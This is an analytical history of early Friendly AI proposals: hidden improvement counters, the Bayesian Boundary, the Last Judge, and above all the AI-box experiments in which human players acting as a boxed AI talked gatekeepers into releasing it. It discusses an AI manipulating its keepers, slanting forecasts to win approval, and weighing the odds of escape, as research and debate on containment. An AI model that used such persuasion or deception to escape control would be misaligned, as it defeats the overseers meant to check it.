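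Yudkowsky thought the emergency code would be more effective if the AI did not know about it. He considered this fair as long as an AI that found the code later would agree that its younger self had needed it. The programmers could therefore hide the code from the AI, although the AI was not allowed to hide anything from them. Because the code would work without the AI's consent at the time, it was a small element of containment in a design based on agreement.

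Yudkowsky called the counter "only a makeshift safeguard". He acknowledged that it counts improvements without measuring their quality, so it would miss a takeoff that came from a few very good ones. It would also miss an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. An AI might delete the code, mistaking it for a bug, and a more mature one might notice that something had switched it off for eight hours and object. He still thought every self-improving system should have a counter, because it was easy to build and gave about 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort.

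### Controlled ascent and the Bayesian boundary

The counter was meant to give programmers time for a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that could begin a hard takeoff waits while they finish work on its goals. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during the wait. He wanted it to be short compared with the usual gap between competing projects, so that a less careful project could not overtake theirs. He also thought no AI would accept a permanent delay, or a series of short delays that it recognised as a loss of nerve.

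A controlled ascent is possible only until the AI reaches the Bayesian Boundary, where it can predict whatever its programmers will say and so learns nothing from hearing it. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after a statement *S* as P(*H*) × P(*S*|*H*) ÷ P(*S*). If the AI was already certain that the programmers would make the statement, P(*S*|*H*) and P(*S*) are both 1, so its belief in *H* stays the same.

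This did not alarm Yudkowsky. He expected a Friendly AI to act on anything its programmers would have had good reason to tell it, without waiting to be told. Most of the special rules would lapse at this stage, because they guard against mistakes that he thought a superintelligence would no longer make. An AI might conclude too early that it had reached this stage, but he thought it equally likely to underestimate itself, and it would lose almost nothing by waiting a little longer.

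This is reassuring only if the AI's goals are already good. If they aren't, the programmers lose their influence at the Boundary, and the AI itself judges when it has reached that point. Yudkowsky noticed a similar problem with controlled ascent. An AI that fully understood why it should slow down would probably be Friendly enough to manage a fast takeoff safely. He hoped a less developed AI would still agree to wait if it simply believed it could be wrong.

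### Regulation and Hibbard's reply

Yudkowsky wanted other projects to adopt these ideas but did not want a government to require them. He expected Congress to choose whichever rule sounded most unbreakable. He also argued that the most advanced projects would have the best researchers, who would also be the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. He thought a review board would help only if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and that the board would impose its ideas on all the others too. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring programmers to write code in well-separated modules, where people who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge how well a project was doing.

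Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this ignored who would own the machines. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers belonging to rich organisations, not on a researcher's five-thousand-dollar desktop. Companies would build AIs to pursue profit and governments would build them to pursue power, whatever the researchers intended. He wanted a broad public movement to demand regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He also complained that the Institute's guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so an organisation could interpret them to suit itself.

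Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, posted to the SL4 list and another AI mailing list. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the real danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that represented all of humanity, and that anyone without that ability who tried to build an AI would be "effectively committing suicide". He rejected what he saw as Hibbard's assumptions, that many AIs would improve gradually together and that an official could tell from a design whether it was safe. He agreed that the 2001 book was "confessedly incomplete", and said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

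Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard answered that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and that he did not claim to know exactly how to regulate, though he later drafted a rule. Yudkowsky's own book contained a candidate, the improvements counter, since an inspector could check whether a project had installed one. A reluctant company might still set the thresholds too high or count too few things as improvements.

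Hibbard also thought the Institute was trying to control an AI's thoughts when it should be concerned with the AI's values and the people who taught it. He wanted the public to monitor those teachers, and the teachers to pass the same kind of screening as people who control major weapons. His AI would value human happiness, which it would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected, in an exchange that Hibbard quoted in his reply, that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would also satisfy this standard. The AI would seem to work well until it was able to replace people with them. Hibbard later answered that a superintelligence could surely tell a person from a doll. It could, but this ability would not help if it had been trained to want smiles rather than people.

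In a message that Hibbard quoted, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, said he thought the disagreement was mainly about the speed of takeoff. This explains much of it, since a monitoring agency may have no time to act in a hard takeoff. Yet Hibbard's point about enforcement applies at any speed. Yudkowsky had himself written that if computing power became plentiful enough, one project that neglected Friendliness would get ahead of all the careful ones. He thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. Three years after the exchange, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the Institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone but a government would enforce its design.

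### Coherent Extrapolated Volition and the last judge

By 2004 Yudkowsky had a new account of what a Friendly AI should do, which he announced in *Update to Friendly AI theory* (Yudkowsky, 2004) under its first title, "Collective Volition". The proposal starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that the AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree.

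Yudkowsky wrote there that nothing he had tried to write in the previous three years, a period that includes the 2001 book, still matched his thinking by the time he published it. He said that when he began the theory at twenty he was "not even close" to right, though he could see the foundations of the new proposal in that work. He had asked from the start what would happen if the programmers made a mistake, and had seen that an AI with fixed goals would not let anyone change them. The Institute later studied this problem under the name corrigibility. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a later forum discussion, one contributor accepted his view that the book was obsolete but knew people at the Institute who thought it made important points found nowhere else.

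Some of the earlier caution survived. If people's wishes proved too confused to predict, a young AI was to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess. Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the future the AI was about to create and approve or reject it with a single bit, 1 or 0. The judge could stop the AI but not adjust its plans, because anyone who kept adjusting them until they liked the result would in effect be taking over the world. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", he wrote. After a rejection, the programmers could try another design, but he would allow only about three attempts in all. Choosing among three designs would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future.

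Yudkowsky did not firmly commit to having a judge. He thought a finished theory of Friendly AI would show whether one was necessary, and warned that a judge would be hard to set up safely. But when a reader worried that the majority's wishes might crush a minority, he relied on the judge, or on whatever check the theory required. He admitted that the AI could in theory do "arbitrarily awful things", but answered that the judge would have to approve them first.

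Yudkowsky saw that a judge might reject a good future because it was strange. An American of 1800, shown the country in 2000, might have been horrified by interracial marriage. *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a 2005 message to the SL4 list, asks whether a judge would call off the whole plan on learning that humanity's wishes might settle into any of several different outcomes. A judge who can answer only yes or no has no way to ask for a better choice among them.

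Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, considered the proposal an improvement, but pointed out that if the Institute's AI decided not to go ahead, nothing would prevent someone else from building a different one. The same is true if the judge says no. He also expected the American government to take over any project that came close to success. He recalled that in 1977 it had tried to silence a Wisconsin professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device.

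The judge would also have to learn about the future from the AI. If the AI's goals were wrong, it could shape its forecast to win approval, so the veto is useful only if the AI is honest or people can check the forecast independently. Yudkowsky has since written, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, that the proposal should be attempted only with extreme confidence in one's ability to give an AI complicated goals. Without that confidence, a Last Judge would be in much the same position as the gatekeeper of a boxed AI, deciding whether to release it based on what it chose to show them.

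## The two AI-box experiments of 2002

In March and July 2002, two years before he proposed a Last Judge, Yudkowsky tested how well a person would do in a position similar to the judge's. He played a boxed AI in two typed conversations, each with a man who could not imagine being persuaded to release it, and both men released it.

### The argument on the mailing list

The experiments grew out of a years-long argument on the Extropians list. In December 1999 Yudkowsky described how he would fare guarding a mildly superhuman AI, with sixteen times a human's processing power and four times his own intelligence. The AI would run on an isolated computer that could only send text to a terminal, and he would be absolutely determined to keep it there. He thought this "might be a fair fight", because he knew enough about how minds work to notice if something odd was happening to his own. But he expected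 to lose eventually if he let the AI talk to him and did not smash the machine with a sledgehammer. He thought he would have no chance against anything far more intelligent.

He added that in real life he would let the AI out immediately, because he was its friend and releasing it was the right thing to do. After he gave up his early trust in a superintelligence's morals, his case against the box depended much more on the gatekeeper's weakness.

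In October 2000 another subscriber, James Rogers, wrote that he had seen no convincing argument against the controlled growth of an AI, which has to obey the same laws of physics and mathematics as everyone else. He wanted its keepers to limit its computing resources until they had better precautions, and he expected it to still be extraordinarily useful. Dan Fabulich answered that an AI much smarter than its keepers could convince them to let it out, especially if a wider public heard its case. He found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up for good while it begged for a little more access. He added that if the keepers cut off all communication, the AI would be no more use to them than "a giant space heater".

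Fabulich did not really answer Rogers, whose limits were meant to stop the AI from getting so far ahead of its keepers. But Fabulich's reply does apply to any plan to confine an AI that is already superintelligent and keep talking to it.

In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to the Extropians list on 6 July, Yudkowsky (2002) set out the argument as an imaginary conversation that he expected readers to recognise. One person proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other says this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but a more intelligent one would make its keepers want to release it, however secure the box. The first person gives the usual response, that a gatekeeper can always say no, and cannot imagine anything that would make him want to release the AI. The second then offers to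 play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, and to pay ten dollars if he fails to persuade him.

### The two runs

The first gatekeeper was Nathan Russell, in March 2002. Yudkowsky, playing the AI, offered to pay him $10 (the "handicap") if he did not release the AI, but Russell released it.

David McFadzean was the second gatekeeper, in July, with a handicap of $20. By Yudkowsky's later account, McFadzean was better known in the community than the first gatekeeper and knew that the first run had ended with the AI's release. He did not think that result proved anything about him, and after some serious thought he said he still could not imagine what even a superhuman AI could say to get out.

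Yudkowsky corrected another subscriber who assumed that McFadzean's conversation with the AI had taken two hours, saying that it had taken around four. Two hours was the minimum, after which the AI could continue for as long as the gatekeeper was willing to listen. If McFadzean had followed a firm rule to stop at two hours, he would have kept the AI in its box and collected his $20, which suggests that limiting the length of conversations has some value as a precaution.

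The players had agreed in advance only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second run, based on his experience of both. He said he had voluntarily followed the AI player's rules each time and wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's rules. Russell and McFadzean were therefore free to resist in some ways that the published rules forbid, but both released the AI.

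### The protocol

Yudkowsky based the rules on what each side claimed. He claimed that a superhuman AI could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", so the AI player had to win by conversation alone. The gatekeeper claimed that nobody could persuade him once he had made up his mind, so he could not win by avoiding the conversation.

The AI player may not use real-world inducements. Inside the game the AI can promise "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain", but the person playing it cannot pay the gatekeeper, get someone else to pay him, or send thugs to threaten him. These methods might well work, but they would only show that one person can bribe or frighten another. The rule makes persuasion harder for the AI player than it would be for a real AI. A superintelligence might have something valuable to offer, while the gatekeeper in the game has to weigh a real $10 against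 promises he knows are imaginary.

The release must also be voluntary, so it does not count if the AI player tricks the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question. Nor does the AI player win by persuading the gatekeeper to accept plans for an advanced manufacturing device or allow a restricted Internet connection, even though a real AI could use either to escape. A gatekeeper could therefore win the game despite doing something that would be disastrous in a real laboratory.

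The experiment has a minimum time because the gatekeeper says he could hear the AI's arguments and still refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky recommended two hours or more because typing is slow. During the minimum time, the gatekeeper has to talk to the AI and may not turn away from the terminal to listen to classical music. The AI cannot lose before the time is up unless its player concedes, so the gatekeeper may not arrange to destroy the hardware as soon as the AI argues for its freedom.

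This rule removes the defence Yudkowsky had thought most effective in 1999, when he acknowledged that a gatekeeper with a sledgehammer might not lose. The gatekeepers in the experiments had to keep listening, so the results give little information about one who reads a few lines and then destroys the machine.

Other rules compensate for the AI player being only human. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here's a cure for cancer", and both must treat the cure as delivered. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can skip ahead a week. The AI player also decides how any test turns out, so the gatekeeper cannot announce that the cure killed all the patients. The gatekeeper may ask to examine the AI's source code, but the AI player decides what he finds there, because Yudkowsky assumed that the AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts.

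These rules let the AI player claim some achievements that a real AI would have to produce. In a real laboratory, the cure would have to work, and the gatekeeper would have an actual week to sleep, calm down and talk to colleagues. But the rules also let the gatekeeper ignore everything the AI player makes up. In Yudkowsky's example, the gatekeeper says he doesn't care how the AI was built and isn't letting it out.

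The gatekeeper must have sole authority to release the AI, meaning both the physical ability and the social right to decide. A real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor who has a phone, but Yudkowsky regarded that as a separate weakness. The single gatekeeper can ask the AI to answer "advice" from imaginary friends, but cannot consult real friends or make the AI address a committee. This matches the claim being tested, which is about what one determined person would do.

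Relying on a single gatekeeper does not match how people usually guard dangerous things. A bank may require two employees to open its vault, and a project that took containment seriously could do the same with its AI. Yudkowsky suggested several such variants for future tests. In one, the AI has to persuade all or most of a committee. In another, each member is physically able to free the AI but is not allowed to do so without the others. The AI can talk to any member in secret, and members can report those talks truthfully or falsely. He said he did not have time to run anything so complicated, and that anyone who wanted to test these variants would be on their own.

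Within these limits, the players can do almost anything. The AI player is free of the usual ethical constraints on persuasion, and the gatekeeper cannot know whether the AI is honest. Even a telephone call to assure him that it is honest might be another tactic. The gatekeeper can use logic or illogic, refuse outright, or drop out of character. He can win simply by typing "no" every few minutes until the time runs out, which is why the two results surprised people so much.

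Yudkowsky also suggested that the players publish their agreement and the handicap beforehand, and that the loser report the result. If the gatekeeper releases the AI, he sends the message, with a digital signature if he has one. If the AI stays in the box, the AI player sends it. This makes the report more believable, because the sender would probably have preferred the other outcome.

### What one release can prove

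Michael Wiik, another subscriber, called the idea ridiculous the day after the announcement and asked what such experiments would prove. He pointed out that the person playing the AI might lie, and that his first lie could be agreeing to the protocol. Yudkowsky replied that the AI player could not cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, because the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules and is the one who must write "I let the AI out". He added that "if you can get consent, that shows something in itself." This answers the worry that the AI player might deceive the gatekeeper about the result, but the two players could still have broken the rules together, and outsiders have only their word that they didn't.

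Yudkowsky wrote that various people had been planning to build an AI and not let it out until it convinced them that it was Friendly. When he told them that the AI could get control of the people around it despite any digital or physical precautions, they said they could not imagine being convinced against their will. He wrote that the experiments were meant "to show that they are wrong".

Yudkowsky was attacking a universal claim, which a single counterexample can refute. Suppose a gatekeeper says that no conversation would lead them to release the AI, then releases it after talking to Yudkowsky. A superintelligence could have typed the same words, so the claim that even a superintelligence could not get out is false for that gatekeeper in that setting. This argument doesn't require a theory of how persuasiveness grows with intelligence.

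Yudkowsky wanted to support a much wider claim, that a superintelligence would succeed against almost any gatekeeper. For nearly every gatekeeper, there would have to be some words that would secure release, and the superintelligence would have to find them. The two releases show that such words exist for two people. The wider claim also assumes that most other people can be persuaded, that they would still give way when lives rather than twenty dollars depended on their refusal, and that a superintelligence would be better than Yudkowsky at finding the right words. The last assumption is the easiest to accept, since he found them twice, within a few hours each time. The assumption about stakes is much less secure, because neither run tested it.

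Even the narrow result matters to anyone who plans to rely on a box for years. Suppose a boxed AI has a 1% chance of talking its way out in any one conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance that it gets out at least once in a hundred conversations is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. A single short conversation would carry only a 1% risk, so the same figures support both Yudkowsky's distrust of long confinement and the use of a box for a brief test.

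The plan that Yudkowsky described to Wiik also has a problem that does not depend on the experiments. Its supporters meant to release the AI once it had convinced them that it was Friendly. A gatekeeper who says no to everything wins the game but would also keep a Friendly AI in the box permanently, so the plan needs someone who responds to good evidence and not to manipulation.

### Whether such an AI would ever be in a box

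Colin Hales doubted that a boxed AI could ever persuade its jailer to release it. He asked how an AI that had always been isolated could know enough about people to argue with them, and compared such an AI to someone learning the piano by correspondence without fingers, ears or a keyboard. He believed that a mind comes to understand the world by being in it. In his message to Yudkowsky, he concluded that an AI able to talk its way past its jailer "would never be in the bottle in the first place". He argued that if its makers had let it learn about the world and then put a copy into a box, the original would already be free.

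Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to keep proposing boxes anyway. They might suggest sealing a whole laboratory to make a larger box, or training the AI with outside contact and confining it afterwards. He thought these proposals would not matter if he could clearly show that humans cannot keep an AI confined.

The second of those plans avoids much of Hales's objection, because an AI can learn about people without being free to act on them. Language models have since learned a great deal about people from enormous collections of human writing. Hales was right, though, that what an AI knows matters as much as how it is confined. An AI that knows nothing about people is probably easier to contain but less useful, and each thing it learns about them could help it persuade its gatekeeper.

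Hales told Yudkowsky that the scenario was "nice as a game but flawed as a potential real situation", and he objected to what confinement would do to the AI. He wrote that societies lock up offenders with other offenders, and that this doesn't work very well. He argued that an AI that began life in isolation would learn mainly about isolation and deprivation, "a recipe to construct an AI worth fearing". He wanted it out of the box from the first day so that it could learn niceness from people who were open with it, though he accepted that everyone would die if this approach failed.

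This resembles Yudkowsky's complaint about the adversarial attitude, but Hales based it on a comparison with human prisoners, which Yudkowsky had rejected in 2001. Hales had joked at the start that he was waiting for a good reason to take Yudkowsky's $20. He ended with "No sale", so there was no third run on the list.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's protocol, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on the same list, proposed making the situation more realistic by turning it into a role-playing game. He suggested a background story that would give the gatekeeper stronger motives, a committee or an audience in the same room, and an AI player on a computer link. Yudkowsky was interested but asked him to label any results as role-playing, because people who play such games want each side to have a fair chance. He wrote that the experiment could fairly have shown that the AI had no chance at all.

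Sandberg told Yudkowsky that good role-playing needs no winners, and that he wanted to see what happened when the two sides' aims conflicted. He would have allowed the AI only to exchange information. It could offer people code and suggest that they run it, but it could not run the code itself or stop them from examining it for years first. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player decides what every inspection finds, so Sandberg's version would have restored a precaution that those rules remove. Sandberg admitted that the superhuman character in his own current game had no restrictions, which made it delightfully frightening for the players but not very useful for planning.

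### Commitment and secrecy

Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on encryption software, raised the most useful doubt. He told Yudkowsky that he would never have believed people with a seemingly firm commitment could change their minds in two hours, and he agreed that a superintelligence should be far more persuasive. But he wondered how firm the gatekeepers' stated commitment had been. He wanted to know what they imagined would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all.

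Someone who opens the box in the game loses only $10 or $20. He may also be curious about what happens next, or enjoy a good argument. Applying the results to a real gatekeeper requires knowing that Russell and McFadzean imagined the danger vividly enough to care about it, which the outcome alone can't show.

The players had agreed to reveal only the result unless both consented to reveal more. On 9 July, Zero Powers, another subscriber, asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky refused because he did not want people to read a transcript and say it would not have convinced them. He wrote that as long as supporters of boxing did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. He also joked that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives complete control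 of a computer.

On the protocol page, Yudkowsky also argued that secrecy lets both players behave freely, without worrying about embarrassment over the AI's trickery or the gatekeeper's stubbornness. When readers asked how he had done it, he said only that they should "learn to respect the unknown unknowns".

Yudkowsky had a point about hindsight, since an argument that moved someone during a long conversation may look weak to a person reading it afterward. Yet some readers who said "I wouldn't have been convinced" might have been right. A transcript would have helped show whether the gatekeeper gave in because of something particular to him, something about the game, or a weakness most people share. It could also have helped people design better precautions, such as a rule against discussing certain subjects.

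Finney suggested a way to learn more without breaking the secrecy. Before the game, other people would publicly ask the gatekeeper about his reasons for keeping the AI in and suggest more. Anyone could then read how committed he had been, and a change of mind would be more impressive. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point", promised to suggest it next time, and added it to the protocol page.

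On the same page, Yudkowsky limited future tests to people who actually advocated boxing a superhuman AI and who said they could not imagine how it would persuade them. He later relaxed this policy when people offered him thousands of dollars to play. He also warned on that page that, although he sometimes called the AI box an experiment, its results were "strictly anecdotal evidence". This is compatible with his reply to Wiik, because one reliable anecdote can refute the claim that something never happens. But it cannot show how often it would happen, or whether it would happen to a gatekeeper who believed the danger was real.

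## The later games for money, and what five results show

After 2002, Yudkowsky played the role of the boxed AI in three more games, for stakes of up to thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped. He didn't disclose these games until October 2008, near the end of a blog post about attempting the impossible, so until then the public knew only about the two earlier games, both of which he had won.

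### Three games with real stakes

In 2002 Yudkowsky had put up his own money, but in the later games the gatekeepers risked theirs. He wrote that people began offering him sums such as $5,000 if he could convince them to let him out. His condition for playing had been that gatekeepers were sincerely convinced even a superintelligence would fail. These people did not seem to be, and he thought they were just curious. But the money tempted him, and he accepted three challenges after checking that the players could afford to lose.

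A reader later compiled a list that names the three gatekeepers. Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the Institute, released the AI, while Russell Wallace and a player called D. Alex did not.

Yudkowsky gave no dates for these games. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first two to 8 March and 4–5 July 2002. An online history called *AI-Box Experiment* places the other three in 2004 and 2005, but it cites the 2008 post for when he stopped, and that post doesn't give the date. It seems certain only that he played those three between July 2002 and October 2008.

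Yudkowsky stopped playing because, in his words, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." He had made a desperate effort and lost anyway, which wrecked him for that day and the next. He told a reader that he also had an ethical reason, which was that going all out against someone meant practising abilities he did not think he should be practising.

Wallace answered readers' questions without revealing the conversation. He wrote that Yudkowsky had used no cheap tricks. Wallace had taken the question of whether to release the AI seriously throughout, he wrote, but had never been on the verge of agreeing. He said he had been too absorbed to think about the money, and that if there had been an earthquake, he would probably have worked it into the scene before leaving the keyboard.

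### A lesson in attempting the impossible

Yudkowsky mentioned his losses in a post that mainly used his wins as an example. He quoted forum users who could not believe the 2002 results, including one who called him the scariest person they had ever encountered through the Internet. He argued that people who cannot think of an argument that would persuade them have only failed to find one so far. He advised anyone facing such a problem to keep in mind every reason they might fail and still set out to succeed, not merely to try. He would say only that his method involved no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

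Yudkowsky was right that a failure of imagination is weak evidence. He applied the lesson to AI safety, writing that building a Friendly AI is "impossible" in the same sense, and that people should therefore be very suspicious of any solution that takes only an ordinary effort, including proposals to keep an AI in a box. That is a reason to doubt that a box could solve the whole problem, but it has little bearing on using a box as one precaution among several. His two losses also show that a gatekeeper can keep refusing despite a desperate effort to persuade them.

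The story changed as it spread. *AI in a Box Experiment*, a 2016 blog post, calls McFadzean a playwright and reports that the gatekeepers held firm in about 60% of the experiments, although they gave in during three of Yudkowsky's own five games, or 60%.

### Shulman's account

Shulman had intended to be indifferent to the money in his game because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky could not beat anyone who had a meaningful reason outside the game to win, whether money or status. In his view, the win against him had made Yudkowsky overconfident enough to accept the two challenges he went on to lose.

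He wrote this after Yudkowsky proposed a harder version of the game, in which the gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing that the AI has been destroyed. The gatekeeper has also told friends that he will do so immediately, so the AI player can count on only one sentence. Yudkowsky had never played this version, but he gave himself "a decent chance" against someone who believed they could contain a superhuman AI, if the stakes were huge enough to make him play again. Shulman expected him to do worse. Another reader observed that superior intelligence can't help if the message is too short, and suspected that one line of chat was too short.

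Shulman continued to support boxing after letting the AI out. He concluded that the games showed something, but not that Yudkowsky was inhumanly persuasive or that boxing would fail. He also acknowledged that a real gatekeeper would have more to fear from releasing the AI, but might also have more to gain.

Another commenter objected that a system is only as secure as its weakest part. If an AI has a 1% chance of talking its keepers into switching off the safeguards, adding more safeguards cannot make the system more than 99% secure. Shulman replied that other measures could make the AI less likely to try, just as a prisoner with a 1% chance of escape might well stay in his cell if the penalty for failing were execution. The commenter answered that people in North Korean camps have tried to escape at about those odds because staying was so bad. Shulman wrote that the solution was to make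 staying fairly good.

His reply amounts to saying that whether the AI should try to escape depends on what it wants. Suppose it values escaping at *E* and staying and cooperating at *S*, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. With a 1% chance of success, it should stay if *S* is greater than 0.01 × *E*. A small offer would be enough for an AI with limited ambitions. An AI that wants to turn the solar system into computing hardware would need an offer worth 1% of that, and it would have to trust its keepers to honour the deal.

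### What the numbers support

Suppose the five games were independent and Yudkowsky had the same unknown chance of winning each. If that chance were about 15%, he would win three or more games only 2.5% of the time. If it were about 95%, he would win three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning therefore runs from roughly 15% to 95%, which excludes very little.

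The two games of 2002 gave an interval of about 16% to 100% for the release rate. The three later games lowered the upper bound slightly and barely changed the lower one. They made Yudkowsky look less formidable, but they did not make it plausible again that gatekeepers hardly ever give in. If only one gatekeeper in a hundred would release him, the chance of three or more releases in five games would be about 1 in 100,000.

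Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes ones. Chance could easily produce this pattern, though many readers have concluded from it that he could win only when little money was at risk. If the stakes made no difference, the probability that both low-stakes games would be among his three wins is 3/5 × 2/4, or 3 in 10.

Shulman's explanation fits the results somewhat better. If his game belongs with the two from 2002, because he did not care about the money, Yudkowsky won all three games against indifferent gatekeepers and lost the other two. By chance, his three wins would fall in exactly those games 1 time in 10. But this grouping came after everyone knew the results, and it depends on Shulman's own description of his state of mind. Wallace also said he was not thinking about the money, yet he kept the AI in. It would take roughly forty games of each kind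 to distinguish a true 60% chance of winning from a true 30% chance four times out of five.

All these figures also assume that the gatekeepers were typical people, that every game became public, and that the players reported the results honestly.

### Secrecy and missing games

The secrecy rule makes it hard to check whether the players were honest. After the 2008 post, one reader asked how anyone could know that Yudkowsky had not invented Wallace. Wallace replied that he had not let the AI out. Shulman later expanded on this, arguing that someone who had arranged his wins in advance would be unlikely to go on to accept large bets and lose them.

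This is a good answer to the charge of fraud, but a gatekeeper might honestly release the AI for a reason that would not apply in a laboratory. Several readers suspected that someone worried about AI might give in so that other people would take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky denied using any trick that violated the spirit of the experiment, but outsiders cannot tell whether such a motive affected a gatekeeper.

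One critic, in *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), thought the rules let the AI player win too easily. If the AI player can simply declare that he has delivered a cure for cancer, he can presumably also declare that he has delivered a text that compels the gatekeeper to open the box. A reader named Oscar Cunningham replied that the rule should cover only things that both players agree the AI could produce, and the gatekeeper denies that such a text could exist. The critic also suggested that Yudkowsky might have threatened the gatekeepers' families. When readers told him that the rules forbid this, he answered that he could not rationally be convinced of anything about the conversation until he saw it. Another reader pointed out that a transcript could be fake too.

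A later commenter suggested that a trusted third person read the conversation and publish the answers to a few questions, such as whether the AI player bribed the gatekeeper or whether the gatekeeper conceded in order to publicise the danger of AI. The players would keep their privacy, and outsiders could rule out the least interesting explanations.

Unreported games are another problem. Most people expect the gatekeeper to win, so a gatekeeper who does has little reason to write about it. Yudkowsky left the three later games off his protocol page, explaining that he "never got around to adding" them, and the page still lists only his two wins. In a follow-up to the 2008 post, he invited other people to play and asked them to announce every game and its stakes beforehand, so that readers would have some idea of the statistics. He had plenty of would-be gatekeepers but had much more trouble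 finding people willing to play the AI.

### Prisoners and institutions

The games also tested a single gatekeeper rather than an institution. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on the forum of the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, Byzantine Laser wanted to know what tactics the AI players had used so that people could work out how to resist them. Anders Sandberg, who posted there as Arenamontanus, offered a colleague's counterexample that prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, yet very few talk their way out. A jailer works within a system that checks his decisions and can punish him for disloyalty, and a system can be much harder to convince than a person.

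Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of the AI's outside connections to people who have little or no contact with it. Another participant noted that psychologists talk to prisoners without having the keys to their cells. Sandberg warned that an AI could also escape if someone followed its seemingly harmless advice or ran a program it had written. He proposed sending its answers to someone other than the person asking the questions.

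Suppose three keepers must all agree to a release, and each decides independently. If each would give in 60% of the time, the AI gets out about 22% of the time, and if each would give in 15% of the time, that falls to about 0.3%. As with Drexler's bridge cables, the improvement depends on independence. A single AI might find an argument that works on all three, or convince one keeper to persuade the others. Keepers who never talk to the AI are a better safeguard than extra people in the same conversation.

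Sandberg recognised that the comparison with prisoners is limited, because a prisoner is about as intelligent as the guards. Nobody knows whether an institution that holds people would hold a superintelligence. He thought people might never learn whether their precautions were paranoid, prudent or a waste of effort. He still considered the two games of 2002 a good reason not to be overconfident. He also wanted someone to run the experiment properly, without the secrecy, and to test whether an AI could talk its way past a group. He doubted this would happen soon, because many of the people best able to do it had already convinced themselves and thought they had more productive work.

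### Games by other players

The most active of the later players was Tuxedage, a member of the LessWrong forum. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, against a player called SoundLogic. After receiving many invitations to play, Tuxedage accepted the two highest bidders. Each paid $300 to play and would have owed another $750 for releasing the AI, with the winnings going to the Institute. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage reported losing both games.

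Tuxedage gave the overall record as three wins and three losses, but this seems to combine games in both roles. In four games as the AI, Tuxedage won only against SoundLogic.

Before the two paid games, the players made these estimates of the chance that the AI would get out:

| Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper's estimate | Tuxedage's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexei | 2% | 90% | AI stayed in |
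| Anonymous player | Less than 1% | 85% | AI stayed in |

The results suggest that Tuxedage was overconfident, but the gatekeepers came away thinking that they had been overconfident themselves. Alexei wrote that he had come close to losing a couple of times, and now gave Tuxedage an 80% chance against an average person. The anonymous player put the chance at 90%. These estimates may be too high because, as Tuxedage acknowledged, people who have paid $300 for an experience have a reason to find it impressive.

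Alexei's game also used a different rule, which let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the imagined world. If the AI claimed that people were dying while it remained locked up, he could reply that in this world nobody died. He believed he would have lost under the original rules. The anonymous gatekeeper thought there was a large chance that he, too, would have given in if Tuxedage had not written in such detail about earlier games. This is some evidence that, as Byzantine Laser had supposed, knowing about past attempts helps people resist new ones. Yudkowsky's secrecy may therefore have preserved the sense of an unknown danger while also making future gatekeepers easier to persuade.

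Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a 2024 game with no money at stake. Datawitch had been so sure of winning that preparation seemed unnecessary, but gave in after about four hours to a housemate named Ra. Unlike most pairs of players, the two knew each other well, though Datawitch pointed out that an AI could learn as much from a person's private messages. Some readers did not see why the result mattered, since Datawitch knew that nothing dangerous would get out. Datawitch replied that the game was also far easier than the real task, because the AI player was not superintelligent and the gatekeeper had to hold out for only two hours, not as a full-time job.

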